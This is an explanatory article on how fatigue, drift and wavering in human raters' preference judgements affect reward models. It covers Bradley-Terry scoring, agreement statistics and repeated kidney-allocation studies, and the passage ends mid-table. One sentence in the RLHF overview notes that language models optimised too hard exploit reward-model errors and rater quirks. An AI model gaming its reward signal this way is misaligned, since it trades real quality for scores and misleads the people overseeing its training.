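# Fatigue and instability in the human value judgements used to train reward models

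## How human judgements become a reward model, and what makes them reliable

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores an AI system's outputs to estimate how much people would like them. Developers build one by collecting human judgements, usually choices between two answers to the same request, and fitting the model until its scores predict those choices. They then train a language model to produce answers that score well. The whole method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

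Raters are the people who supply the judgements, though some studies call them annotators, labellers or participants. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes a core assumption of the method, which is that raters' answers reflect stable and true preferences. But people do not always give the same answer twice, because they tire, hurry, change their minds, or had no view on the question to begin with. How much this matters depends partly on how a reward model handles conflicting answers.

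### From a comparison to a score

In *Lecture 2* of his course on RLHF, Nathan Lambert gives a simple comparison between two answers to a request for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. Answer A names Rayleigh scattering and explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. Answer B attributes the colour to light interacting with "the atmosphere and stuff". A rater picks A. Lambert gives a harder comparison in *Lecture 8*, between two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, which the rater can judge only by taste.

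On many interfaces, annotators record how strongly they prefer a response as well as which one they prefer. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale that forces a choice. Developers usually reduce these ratings to a binary label, chosen or rejected, before training, so faint and strong preferences count the same. Llama 2's developers tried to use preference strength by adding a term to the training formula that encouraged wider score gaps for stronger preferences. They removed it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements at scale.

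Raters can also rank several answers at once. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models, describes a team of about 40 contractors who ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. These pairs are not independent. If a tired rater ranks the best of nine answers last, that one mistake reverses eight comparisons.

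The step from choices to scores uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. Each output has a hidden strength p, a positive number, and the chance that a rater prefers A to B is A's share of the total:

P(A over B) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

A neural network naturally produces numbers of any size, positive or negative, so developers write each strength as p = exp(r), where r is the score. Dividing top and bottom by exp(r(A)) then gives

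P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Only the difference between the scores matters. Adding 10 to every score would change no prediction. The difference works as the gap in Elo points between two chess players does, as *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) explains: a gap of zero means even odds, and a wider gap means a more predictable result.

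Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. For one comparison the loss, the quantity that training drives down, is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The difference inside the brackets is the reward margin. The loss is 0.69 at a margin of 0 and 0.13 at a margin of 2. At a margin of −2, where the model confidently favours the answer the rater rejected, the loss is 2.13. This heavy penalty is the same whether the model or the rater was wrong.

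A simple way to use a reward model is to generate several answers, keep those with the highest scores and train the language model on them. InstructGPT used reinforcement learning instead. The language model wrote an answer to a prompt, the reward model scored it, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusted the language model towards higher scores. OpenAI subtracted a penalty from the score that grew as the language model moved away from its starting point, because too much optimisation for the score leads the model to exploit the reward model's errors. The optimisation also pushes the language model to satisfy any quirks in the raters' judgements that the reward model has learned.

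Human judgements are no longer the only source of such training signals. Developers also use automatic checks where an answer is plainly right or wrong, as in mathematics, and AI feedback, which costs less than a cent per prompt, compared with one to ten dollars or more for a human preference. Lambert reports in *Lecture 7* of his 2026 course that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a lasting competitive advantage, and that the best mixes in recent research send hard cases to people and most of the rest to AI. He also cites a practitioners' rule of thumb that human preference data have high noise and low bias, while AI preference data have low noise and high bias. This rule does not show whether human inconsistency is only noise, which averages out.

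### Two kinds of agreement

Annotation teams mostly check their data by measuring inter-rater agreement, which is how often different raters give the same answer to the same item. In the InstructGPT project, the raters who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a separate group who produced none of it agreed 77.3% of the time. OpenAI called these rates quite high for such a complex task.

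Test-retest agreement, sometimes called intra-rater agreement, is how often one rater gives the same answer to the same item on two occasions. Published work reports it far less often than inter-rater agreement, but neither measure can replace the other. Suppose ten raters judge one pair of answers, and five always choose A while the other five always choose B. Test-retest agreement is 100%, but two raters picked at random agree only 44% of the time. If all ten instead toss a coin, both kinds of agreement are near 50%. Low inter-rater agreement may therefore mean that raters hold different values or that their answers are unreliable, and only repeated questions can distinguish the two cases.

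Perfect test-retest agreement would not show that a rater's judgements are correct. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) treats labelling as a form of measurement and borrows the social sciences' distinction between reliability, which is whether a measurement repeats, and validity, which is whether it is correct. A rater who always picks the longer answer is reliable, but his choices don't measure quality. Poor reliability still reduces validity, because if a rater's answer changes between Monday and Thursday while his preference stays the same, at least one of the two answers is wrong.

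### Correcting for chance

Raw percentages flatter raters when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose that a rater judges 100 chatbot replies as acceptable or unacceptable, and judges the same replies again a week later, with these invented counts:

| | Second week: acceptable | Second week: unacceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First week: acceptable | 80 | 5 | 85 |
| First week: unacceptable | 5 | 10 | 15 |
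| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

The two sets of answers match on 90 replies out of 100. But a rater who called 85% of replies acceptable each week without reading them would also match himself often: 0.85 × 0.85 of the time on "acceptable" and 0.15 × 0.15 on "unacceptable", which adds up to 74.5%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room the rater's agreement fills. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, gives the formula

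κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

which here comes to (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or 0.61. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means that the answers conflict more often than chance would produce. Cohen designed the measure for two raters, but the arithmetic is the same for one rater on two occasions.

If the rater had split the replies evenly, with 45 in each matching cell and 5 in each of the others, chance agreement would have been 50% and the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80. This sensitivity to the mix of answers makes kappas hard to compare across studies. One remedy is to set chance agreement at one divided by the number of options, whatever answers the raters gave. James describes this correction as Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein's S, and many studies report it as free-marginal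 kappa. It gives 0.80 for both sets of counts. However, with this correction a rater may appear skilled simply by favouring the common answer.

Rating scales call for weighted kappa, which penalizes small changes in rating less than large ones. Ordinary kappa penalizes a change from 4 to 5 as much as a change from 1 to 5. On a five-point scale, linear weights penalize a one-step change a quarter as much as a four-step change, and quadratic weights penalize it a sixteenth as much. Quadratic weighted kappa can therefore be high even when raters hardly ever repeat their exact rating.

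### From agreement to a flip rate

To know how many labels are wrong, a developer needs the flip rate, written e, which is the chance that a recorded answer is the opposite of the one the rater would normally give. An agreement figure is not enough, because a mismatch shows that at least one answer was wrong but not which.

With two options, a rater's answers on two occasions match in two ways. Both can be the normal answer, with probability (1 − e)², or both can be flipped, with probability e². Adding them gives

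agreement = (1 − e)² + e² = 1 − 2e(1 − e)

Solving for the flip rate e, and taking the root below one half, gives e = (1 − √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2. Test-retest agreement of 90% then implies a flip rate of about 5.3%, and 80% implies about 11.3%. The flip rate is roughly half the mismatch rate because a flip in either answer can cause a mismatch.

The derivation assumes that flips are independent and equally likely on every item, but flip rates vary between real items. If a rater never wavers on 80% of the comparisons and chooses at random on the other 20%, agreement is again 90%, but the average flip rate is 10%, nearly twice what the formula gives. In general, if flips are independent and no item has a flip rate above one half, 90% agreement is compatible with average flip rates from 5.3% to 10%, and 80% agreement with rates from 11.3% to 20%.

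A rater's two answers are not independent if the rater remembers the first. If a rater recalls and repeats half of the first answers, and answers the other half afresh with a flip rate of 11.3%, agreement rises from 80% to 90%, which halves the disagreement even though the rater is no more reliable. A longer gap between sessions reduces this problem, but it also gives the rater time to change their mind, so the two answers can differ without either being a mistake.

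### Why an unsteady rater can still fit the model

The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that a rater will choose one response over another, so inconsistent answers alone do not refute it. A rater who chooses A over B 75% of the time will give matching answers on two occasions with probability 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5%. Studies that repeat a question many times may instead report response stability, the share of answers that match the rater's most frequent one. For the same rater, that share settles near 75%, so the two figures describe identical behaviour.

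Training works well with such a rater. If the dataset contains this comparison 100 times, with A chosen in 75 of them, the average loss is lowest when σ(margin) equals 0.75, a margin of about 1.1. Without the 25 contrary answers, training would push the margin as wide as possible, and the model would not reflect how close the two outputs are.

What the basic formula cannot supply is an error rate that stays put when the choice is easy. As the margin grows, the predicted chance of a contrary answer shrinks towards zero, yet people misread questions and hit the wrong key on easy items too. For this reason the 2017 paper *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, in which raters compared short clips of an agent's behaviour, built in a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) notes that the earlier paper does not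 explain the choice of 10%, and estimates the rate from data instead. Half of all random answers land on the intended side anyway, so 10% random answering amounts to a flip rate of 5% on the easiest comparisons. The effect on test-retest agreement follows from the two formulas:

| Reward margin | Chance of choosing the higher-scored output | Test-retest agreement | Test-retest agreement with 10% random answers |
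|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 60.7% | 58.6% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 79.0% | 73.5% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 91.0% | 83.2% |
| Very large | near 100% | near 100% | 90.5% |

*B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark that replaces people with simulated raters, models these two sources of inconsistency separately. One setting controls how closely choices follow the underlying reward, and another flips a fixed share of the answers afterwards. With real raters, researchers can distinguish the two only by looking at easy and hard comparisons separately. A single agreement figure for a whole dataset mixes them, and it will fall if the developer just includes more close pairs.

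*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports significant disagreement even between raters who understood the task alike and were trying to be consistent. It points to pairs of similar outputs as a source of disagreement, and these are common because both outputs come from the same model. A small retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) suggests that single raters are also inconsistent on close pairs. Ten participants repeated their comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier choices. Their "slightly better" answers showed low consistency, so the researchers used only the "much better" answers to test their models. Ten people are too few for a reliable general figure, but the result is in the direction that Bradley-Terry predicts.

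A different problem arises when the probability itself changes. The model needs one fixed score for each output, but Lambert argues in *Lecture 8* that preferences drift during and after labelling and depend on context and framing. Suppose a rater chooses A 90% of the time in the morning and 60% of the time in the evening. Over equal numbers of morning and evening sessions, the rater chooses A 75% of the time, so a reward model would fit the same margin of 1.1 as for a rater who is steadily at 75%. That margin is wrong for both the morning and the evening. Repeating comparisons could reveal the difference. The first rater's answers would match 82% of the time within a morning, 52% within an evening and 58% between the two, whereas the steady rater's would match 62.5% of the time in every case.

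### Names for the ways answers change

Several different processes can lie behind a changed answer or a shifting average:

- Fatigue is a decline in the care or quality of answers that comes from the length or repetition of the task.
- Satisficing means giving a merely acceptable answer to save effort, which a rater can do from the first question.
- Drift is a gradual change over time in how a rater applies the same question or scale.
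- Attrition is the loss of raters before the end, which can shift the average answer although no individual has changed.
- A non-attitude is an answer from someone who holds no opinion on the matter.
- A constructed preference is one that the rater forms while answering, from whatever the question makes salient.
- A real change of mind leaves the rater with a new view, and each answer was sincere when the rater gave it.

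These leave different traces, and a simple retest misses some of them. A rater may repeat a constructed preference perfectly as long as the wording stays the same. Satisficing can even raise agreement. In *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues describe straightlining, in which a rater keeps selecting the same option regardless of the content. A rater who always clicks the left-hand answer will score 100% on a retest that keeps the answers in place, and about 50% on one that shuffles them.

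Fatigue is easier to detect because it should increase over a session. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that if queries come in a non-random order, the later ones may systematically get worse labels. That would damage a reward model more than the same number of randomly scattered errors, because the bad labels would be concentrated in particular kinds of content. In 2023, they knew of no study that had measured this effect in reinforcement learning. Their evidence that people answer differently late in a task came from survey research.

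## The same kidney-allocation questions asked in ten sessions

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested whether people give the same answer when asked the same moral question repeatedly. Raters chose which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. They answered 60 of these questions in each session and could take part in ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the questions appeared in every session.

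### Two patients and one kidney

The researchers described each patient by a few facts. Study One used four: the decades of life that the patient would gain from the transplant, the number of child dependents, alcoholic drinks per day before diagnosis, and serious crimes committed. Study Two used five, which appear in this repeated question:

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained from the transplant | 10 | 20 |
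| Elderly dependents | 1 | 0 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 3 |
| Weekly hours of work possible afterwards | 20 | 40 |
| Weight | Underweight | Obese |

Raters split almost evenly on this pair, choosing Patient A in 52.9% of all answers. Each study repeated three pairs the researchers expected to be controversial and three they expected to be easy. In one easy pair from Study Two, both patients would gain ten years of life, but one had waited seven years and the other only one. The patient who had waited longer could also work more hours after the transplant and had a normal weight, while the other was morbidly obese. Raters chose the patient who had waited longer 99.5% of the time.

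The repeated pairs appeared once per session in Study One and twice per session in Study Two. Boerstler and colleagues shuffled the order of the facts and swapped the patients between left and right to make the pairs harder to recognise. These changes also make a steady bias towards one side, or towards whichever fact comes first, look like wavering. In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue that accurately estimating the size of framing effects requires showing the different versions to the same people. Boerstler and colleagues' raters each saw different versions of the same pair, but their stability scores combine any such bias with real wavering.

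The raters came from Prolific, an online recruitment site, and needed at least 50 earlier submissions and an approval rating of 98% or more. The researchers dropped every session in which a rater failed an attention check, which was a question where the transplant would shorten one patient's life. They also dropped extremely slow answers and anyone who gave fewer than 300 of the 600 answers requested. This left 19 of 30 raters in Study One and 52 of 82 in Study Two. The raters who remained were probably more careful than the others, so the results may understate how much ordinary raters waver.

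### Stability on easy and controversial pairs

For each pair, the researchers measured response stability, the percentage of a rater's answers that matched the rater's more frequent choice. The lowest possible score is 50%.

Average stability on the six easy pairs was between 98.9% and 99.6%. It was lower on the pairs that the researchers expected to be controversial:

| Pair | Share of answers for the more popular patient | Average response stability | Standard deviation between raters |
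|---|---|---|---|
| Study One, pair 1 | 92.0% | 95.3% | 12.3 points |
| Study One, pair 2 | 92.1% | 93.9% | 13.4 points |
| Study One, pair 3 | 59.0% | 89.7% | 15.1 points |
| Study Two, pair 1 | 63.2% | 85.8% | 14.1 points |
| Study Two, pair 2 | 52.9% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| Study Two, pair 3 | 71.9% | 87.9% | 14.5 points |

The first two pairs in Study One turned out not to be very controversial. The other four divided raters, and stability for those pairs was between 86% and 90%.

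Raters differed greatly in consistency. On each controversial pair in Study Two, between 15 and 23 people never changed their answer, while eight or nine scored below 70%. (The published counts add up to 55 people, although there were only 52 raters.) Only five raters never changed their answer to any of the six repeated questions.

### Why 86% stability is lower than it sounds

Response stability makes unsteady raters look more consistent than they are, because it measures how often a rater gives their more frequent answer, whichever answer that turns out to be. Suppose a rater sees a pair twice and tosses a coin each time. Half the time the two answers match and stability is 100%. Otherwise it is 50%. The average is 75%, although the rater has no preference.

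More repeats reduce this bias but don't remove it. Six coin tosses can come out in 64 equally likely sequences. Two of them split 6–0, twelve split 5–1, thirty split 4–2 and twenty split 3–3. The larger side averages 3.94 out of six, so the expected stability is 66%. The same calculation gives these results:

| Times the rater sees the pair | Expected stability of a coin-flipper | Apparent instability |
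|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 25% |
| 6 | 66% | 34% |
| 10 | 62% | 38% |
| 20 | 59% | 41% |

An instability of 15% over ten presentations is therefore about 40% of what pure chance would produce. In Study Two the raters saw each repeated pair about 18 times on average, and their instability on the controversial pairs was about a third of a coin-flipper's. The bias mostly affects the least steady raters. For someone who chooses A 75% of the time, expected stability over ten presentations is 75.5%, a bias of only half a percentage point. About nine in ten coin-flippers would score below 70% over 18 presentations, so the eight or nine raters who scored that low on each controversial pair may have had no preference between the two patients.

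Instability, like a flip rate, is also lower than the rate at which two answers conflict. The averages and standard deviations in Study Two imply that two answers from the same rater would conflict roughly 18% to 22% of the time on the controversial pairs, so a developer who asked these questions only twice would see test-retest agreement of about 80%. That agreement alone would be consistent with an average flip rate anywhere from 11.3% to 20%. The many repetitions narrow the range to about 12% to 14%, or a little more after allowing for the bias.

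### Slips, haste and close calls

Study Two let raters correct accidental clicks on the wrong patient, which could otherwise explain changed answers. After each choice, a window showed which patient would receive the kidney, and the rater had to confirm or go back. Raters went back in under 2% of trials on every repeated pair, including the controversial ones.

This makes misclicks an unlikely explanation for instability of 12% to 14%, but it does not rule out other slips. Some raters may have confirmed by reflex. The window also named only "Patient A" or "Patient B", so it would not help someone who had misread the patients' details. The easy pairs are better evidence against slips, because a misclick should be about as likely on an easy pair as on a hard one, yet raters departed from their usual answer on easy pairs at most about 1% of the time. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*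 in effect assumed a flip rate of 5% on easy pairs, which is too high for these raters, although the attention checks had already removed some careless sessions.

Haste does not explain the results well either. When Boerstler and colleagues kept only the answers in Study Two that took at least nine seconds, average stability across the repeated pairs was 92.1%, compared with 93.1% for all answers. On the controversial pairs, answers that went against a rater's usual choice took a median of eight seconds, compared with six for the usual choice. The researchers pooled all raters' answers for this comparison, so a few slow and inconsistent raters could account for part of the difference. A rater's average time on a controversial pair correlated only weakly with their stability on it (−0.16).

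The number of facts to compare was not the main problem either. One easy pair had a stability of 99.0% even though it differed on all five facts, as all three controversial pairs did.

The evidence for closeness was stronger. The researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each rater's choices to estimate how much weight the rater gave each fact, then added up the weighted facts to give each patient a priority score. On the controversial pairs in Study Two, choices were more stable when the two patients' scores were further apart (correlation 0.43). Part of this link may come from the method, because the fitted choices included the repeated pairs, and wavering on a pair brings its two scores closer together. Still, the repeated pairs were a minority of the questions, and the Bradley-Terry model predicts this result.

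A rater who finds two patients close may be torn or indifferent. Boerstler and colleagues point out that an indifferent rater may choose different patients on different days while following the same principles. They add that the result still matters to the patients, so an AI system that allocates kidneys should recognise when a rater has no clear preference. Close pairs are the most informative about where a rater draws the line between two options, so methods that choose questions adaptively often look for them. However, a single answer is least reliable on these pairs.

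### A separate model for every session

The repeated questions covered only six pairs, so the researchers also trained a separate model on each rater's answers from each session. They then compared the models' predictions on every possible pair of patients, 5.76 million in Study Two. Two models of the same rater agreed on 79.6% of these predictions on average, while models of different raters agreed on 73.4%.

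Sixty answers are not enough to learn a person's views exactly, so models trained on different sessions would disagree somewhat even if the person always decided the same way. To estimate how much, the researchers generated answers from a fixed rule. It gave the kidney to whoever had waited longer, broke ties by number of dependents, and then went through the other facts in the same way. Models trained on separate sessions of these answers agreed 88.6% of the time, nine points more than models trained on people's answers. Boerstler and colleagues concluded that people change how they decide from one session to the next.

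That conclusion goes further than the comparison allows. A rater with fixed priorities who sometimes chooses the lower-scored patient, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, would also produce session models that agree less than those of an error-free rule. A better baseline would add the right amount of random error to the fixed rule. The small gap between people's agreement with themselves and with others is also misleading. The models compared between raters were trained on all of each person's sessions, while those compared within a rater were trained on one session each. Training on less data lowers agreement, so people probably agree with themselves more than this comparison suggests.

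Study Two showed each repeated question twice per session, which could help separate random error from changes between days. If moods or priorities shift from day to day, answers should match more often within a session than between sessions. Response stability pools all the answers, so it cannot show whether this happened, or whether raters became less consistent as a session went on, as fatigue would predict. A larger follow-up over five sessions examined changes in raters' decision models more closely.

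### Earlier retests with moral dilemmas

Psychologists had already asked people the same moral questions more than once, mostly using sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone must decide whether to sacrifice one person to save several. In *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?* (2017), Helzer and colleagues asked 122 adults to judge five actions in such dilemmas as appropriate or not, and to judge them again at least eight days later. Participants' average answers in the two sessions correlated at 0.66, and the researchers concluded that moral judgement was strongly consistent.

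Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, found the same average correlation and were more worried by it. They gave 288 people six dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart, and changed the characters' names between sessions to make the stories harder to recognise. Answers ran from 1 ("Definitely should do it") to 7 ("Definitely should not do it"). Almost half of the ratings changed, and an average of 14% crossed from one side of the midpoint to the other. These reversals ranged from 8% for a dilemma about a surgeon who could kill one patient to provide organs for five others to 20% for one about diverting poisonous gas from a room with five workers to a room with one.

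The two studies can support different conclusions because correlation and reversals measure different things. Helzer and colleagues averaged each person's five answers before comparing sessions. If someone changes from yes to no on one dilemma and from no to yes on another, the average stays the same. Correlation also depends on how much people differ from each other. In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study, the surgeon dilemma had the fewest reversals but a below-average correlation of 0.61. For a reward model that learns from single choices, the reversal rate is more useful. That rate is close to the 18% to 22% of conflicting answers implied by the controversial kidney pairs, although the seven-point scale also let people move to the midpoint.

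Some reversals could be real changes of mind. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tested this by asking the questions a third time, with 241 people remaining in the analysis. Someone who had found a good reason to change should usually keep the new answer. But people who had reversed their answer to a dilemma had about five times the odds of reversing it in the third session as people who had not. Only about 19% of the reversals between the first two sessions came from participants who said they had changed their minds after thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them. This pattern fits people who are close to undecided on particular dilemmas and waver each time they see them.

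People's answers became slightly more consistent. The average correlation rose from 0.66 between the first two sessions to 0.74 between the second and third. Attrition does not explain this. *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020), an earlier analysis of the same study, included only people who completed all three sessions and found a similar rise, from 0.67 to 0.74. Participants may have settled on a view or remembered their previous answers.

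Sacrificial dilemmas are meant to be hard, so they might exaggerate how unstable moral judgement is. Rehren compared their reversal rates with those of 127 people who had rated general moral statements, such as whether it is wrong for rich children to inherit a lot of money while poor children inherit nothing. Average reversal rates for these statements ranged from 10% to 20%, depending on the topic and the interval, and Rehren concluded that the dilemmas were not unusual. However, the surveys of general statements were one year or two and a half years apart, so similar reversal rates after only a week could mean that judgements about the dilemmas are less stable.

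### Whether unsteady choices still have an order

Wavering is less of a problem for a reward model if the preferences behind it are transitive, meaning that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Without transitivity, no set of scores can represent the preferences, because A would need to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A.

Random error makes transitivity difficult to test. A rater who chooses in a circle once may have circular preferences or may have made one uncharacteristic choice. Psychologists have therefore long treated preferences as probabilities. Regenwetter and Dana quote Amos Tversky's 1969 argument for this, that people often choose differently when they face the same pair again. In their own analysis, data from many studies designed to produce circular choices were consistent with transitive preferences.

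*(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment* applied this approach to moral choices, testing three models on 28 people. In the first, each person has one fixed, transitive ranking, and their choices reflect it with some noise. The second is the same but allows very little noise. In the third, the ranking is uncertain and may differ from one choice to the next, but it is always transitive. Everyone's data were consistent with the first and third models. The second performed poorly, and a statistical comparison favoured the third.

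Twenty-eight people is a small sample, and passing these tests does not confirm the Bradley-Terry model, which makes stricter assumptions about how choice probabilities relate to each other. But the result supports assigning scores to moral options, as long as the model allows for people often departing from their usual ranking. A model that treats a person's first answer as a nearly error-free record of a fixed preference would fit these people badly.

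## Kidney-allocation choices followed over five sessions, with models trained on them

Boerstler and colleagues had only 71 raters left across their two studies, too few to compare different kinds of rater. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked similar questions of a much larger group over five sessions. They examined whether people who change their answers also change how they decide, and whether AI models make more mistakes when predicting those people's choices. The study appeared in the proceedings of the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in March 2026.

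### Eight facts and six repeated pairs

The researchers recruited raters through Qualtrics, a survey company, and paid them $12 an hour. Each session contained 60 pairs of patients and took about 22 minutes. Sessions were 45 hours apart on average, and raters who finished all five took a little over eight days.

Every patient had eight facts, as in this repeated pair:

| | Patient A | Patient B |
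|---|---|---|
| Child dependents | 2 | 4 |
| Years of life gained from the transplant | 10 | 15 |
| Years on the waiting list | 9 | 7 |
| Weekly hours of work possible afterwards | 40 | 30 |
| Alcoholic drinks per day before diagnosis | 1 | 0 |
| Past serious crimes | 0 | 2 |
| Weight | Normal | Underweight |
| Chance of rejecting the kidney | 2% | 1% |

Waiting time, working hours, crimes and weight favour Patient A, and the other four facts favour Patient B. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the facts and the patients in a new random order each time. The researchers designed them to differ in the number of trade-offs:

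- Two pairs had seven facts favouring one patient and one favouring the other.
- Two pairs had two facts on each side and four that were equal.
- Two pairs had four facts on each side.

The published values differ slightly from this plan. One of the pairs meant to split seven to one splits six to two, and one of those meant to split four to four splits five to three.

Average response instability ranged from 6% to 20% and was higher on pairs with more trade-offs. Boerstler and colleagues had reported 10% to 18% for their controversial pairs. Most raters in the new study saw each pair only six to ten times. Someone choosing at random would show 34% to 38% instability over that many repeats, so 20% is more than half the level expected by chance.

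These figures do not show how often people waver on kidney choices in general, because a different six pairs would have given different averages. The researchers picked these six from 17 candidates after a pilot with 67 people, aiming for a wide range of agreement between raters.

Keswani and colleagues also looked for patterns in the instability. They fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each rater's choices on the pairs that were not repeated and used it to estimate how far apart the rater placed the two patients in each repeated pair. Leaving out the repeated pairs avoids the circularity in the earlier study's version of this test. Answers were again less stable when the two patients' estimated scores were close. They were also less stable among raters who took longer or gave weight to more facts.

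The researchers concluded that instability is not just random noise, because it varies with how people deliberate. The link between instability and the closeness of the two options does not establish this, because the Bradley-Terry model predicts the same link even for a rater whose priorities never change. The measure of closeness also fails to separate closeness from noise, because erratic answers shrink a rater's fitted weights towards zero and make every pair look close.

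### How the study lost most of its raters

Fewer than a third of the people who took part ended up in the analysis:

| Stage | Raters | Share of those who took part |
|---|---|---|
| Took part | 1,410 | 100% |
| Passed the attention checks | 1,227 | 87% |
| Completed at least three sessions | 404 | 29% |
| Completed at least four sessions | 318 | 23% |
| Completed all five sessions | 132 | 9% |

The researchers analysed the 404 raters with at least three valid sessions, which leaves out 823 people who passed the attention checks. These people may not all have quit early. The appendix describes discarding individual sessions with a failed check, so some may have attended three sessions and lost one. Even so, the loss is heavy. *Temptation* (2024), an online economics experiment, lost 12.6% of its participants over ten days and described this as remarkably low.

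*The Online Laboratory* (2010) explains that dropout is a particular problem in online studies because trying one out takes little time, so people can easily leave once they find it a burden. If those who leave differ from those who stay, the results describe only the latter.

The published instability could be too low because raters with less stable answers may have been more likely to drop out. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), a study in which dropout differed between groups, warns that the people who completed its longer tasks may have been more patient or motivated. In the kidney-allocation sessions, such raters probably read the details of each case more carefully. People with no view on kidney allocation may also leave early, and their answers would be among the least stable.

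The bias could also go in the opposite direction. A rater with a simple, fixed rule may find the 120th pair tedious and quit, while someone who feels torn may find the questions interesting and come back. Some raters may return mainly for the money and click through quickly. Those who stay also have more time to tire or change their minds.

Because so many people dropped out, the data alone put only loose limits on the bias. For the repeated pair with an average instability of 20%, the average across all 1,227 people who passed the checks would be about 7% if none of the 823 missing people ever changed an answer. It would be about 40% if the missing people all answered at random, with a true instability of 50%.

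*A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* could set tighter limits on the effect of dropout because it compared separate groups and kept 89% of its participants. To match the higher dropout elsewhere, its researchers removed ten of the 155 people in each comparison group, taking out the highest scorers in one calculation and the lowest in another. The two results, called Lee bounds, bracket the effect of the dropout. This method does not apply to the kidney study, which had only one group.

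It would be more useful to compare the first-session answers of people who later left with those of people who stayed. Everyone who finished that session saw the six repeated pairs twice, so the researchers could count how often each person's two answers conflicted. The published instability is probably too low if the leavers had more conflicts than the stayers, and probably too high if they had fewer. The researchers could also check whether people who left after two sessions changed their answers more between days than those who stayed. Among the 404 who stayed, they could compare people who completed three, four and five sessions, using only the first three sessions so that everyone had seen each pair equally often.

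Comparing leavers and stayers only on background characteristics would be less convincing. The researchers asked about age, race and gender at the start, but they collected education, employment, religion and politics only from people who finished the fifth session. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* reports that demographic and psychological traits barely predict how inconsistent a rater is, so leavers and stayers could match in age and gender and still differ in stability.

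*Exploring Indicators of Developers' Sentiment Perceptions in Student Software Projects* (2026) shows the value of comparing the answers of people who took part once with those of people who returned. Its 81 participants labelled sentiment in up to four rounds, and 48 of them completed only one. The only robust difference among the baseline variables the researchers tested was that people who completed a single round had given more negative labels than people who returned. Some of those 48 had joined late and had fewer chances to return, so the difference does not show that negative raters were more likely to quit.

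### Measuring change in how a rater decides

A rater can change priorities without changing any answer to six particular pairs. Keswani and colleagues therefore calculated model stability, which compares a rater's decisions across the whole range of possible patients. The calculation has four steps:

1. Fit a logistic regression to the rater's 60 answers from one session. This gives each fact a weight and predicts a choice for any pair.
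2. Fit another logistic regression to the same rater's answers from a different session.
3. Use both models to predict the choice on 10,000 random pairs, and count how often the predictions match.
4. Correct the result for chance, as Cohen's kappa does.

The patients' positions are random, so each model should choose Patient A about half the time, and the two models should agree by chance on about 50% of pairs. If they agree on 85% of pairs, model stability is (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.70. On this scale, the 79.6% agreement that Boerstler and colleagues found between session models of the same rater would be about 0.59.

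As in the earlier study, a low score does not prove that the rater's priorities changed. A rater with fixed priorities could have session models that each predict the preferred patient on 90% of pairs, with independent mistakes. Two such models would match on 0.9² + 0.1², or 82% of pairs, which gives a model stability of 0.64. If noisier answers reduced each model's accuracy to 80%, model stability would fall to 0.36 with no change in priorities.

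Noise alone should lower agreement by the same amount whether two sessions are two days apart or eight. Model stability fell slightly as the gap grew (rank correlation −0.12), which is better evidence of real change. But the effect is small, and the calculation pooled pairs of sessions from different people. Raters who waited longer between sessions may have been less careful from the start.

The researchers also estimated how much each fact contributed to each session's model. They used Shapley values, a method from game theory that divides a prediction among the inputs behind it. To measure how many facts a rater relied on, they converted the contributions into shares s that add up to one and calculated

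entropy = −Σ s ln(s)

Entropy is 0 if one fact decides everything, 0.69 if only two facts count, equally, and 2.08 if all eight count equally. Random answers can also raise it. Someone answering at random would have fairly small fitted weights for every fact, but converting the weights to shares removes their overall size, so that person may look like someone who considers all eight facts.

Another measure, model shift, adds up the squared changes in each fact's importance from one session to the next. If a rater uses only two facts and moves from a 60/40 balance to 50/50 and back, each move adds 0.1² + 0.1², or 0.02. The total is 0.04, even though the rater ended with the original priorities.

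### Four groups of raters

Keswani and colleagues split the raters at the median of response stability and again at the median of model stability. This gave four groups, which followed different patterns over the sessions:

| Repeated answers | Session models | Raters | Pattern over the sessions | Proposed mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
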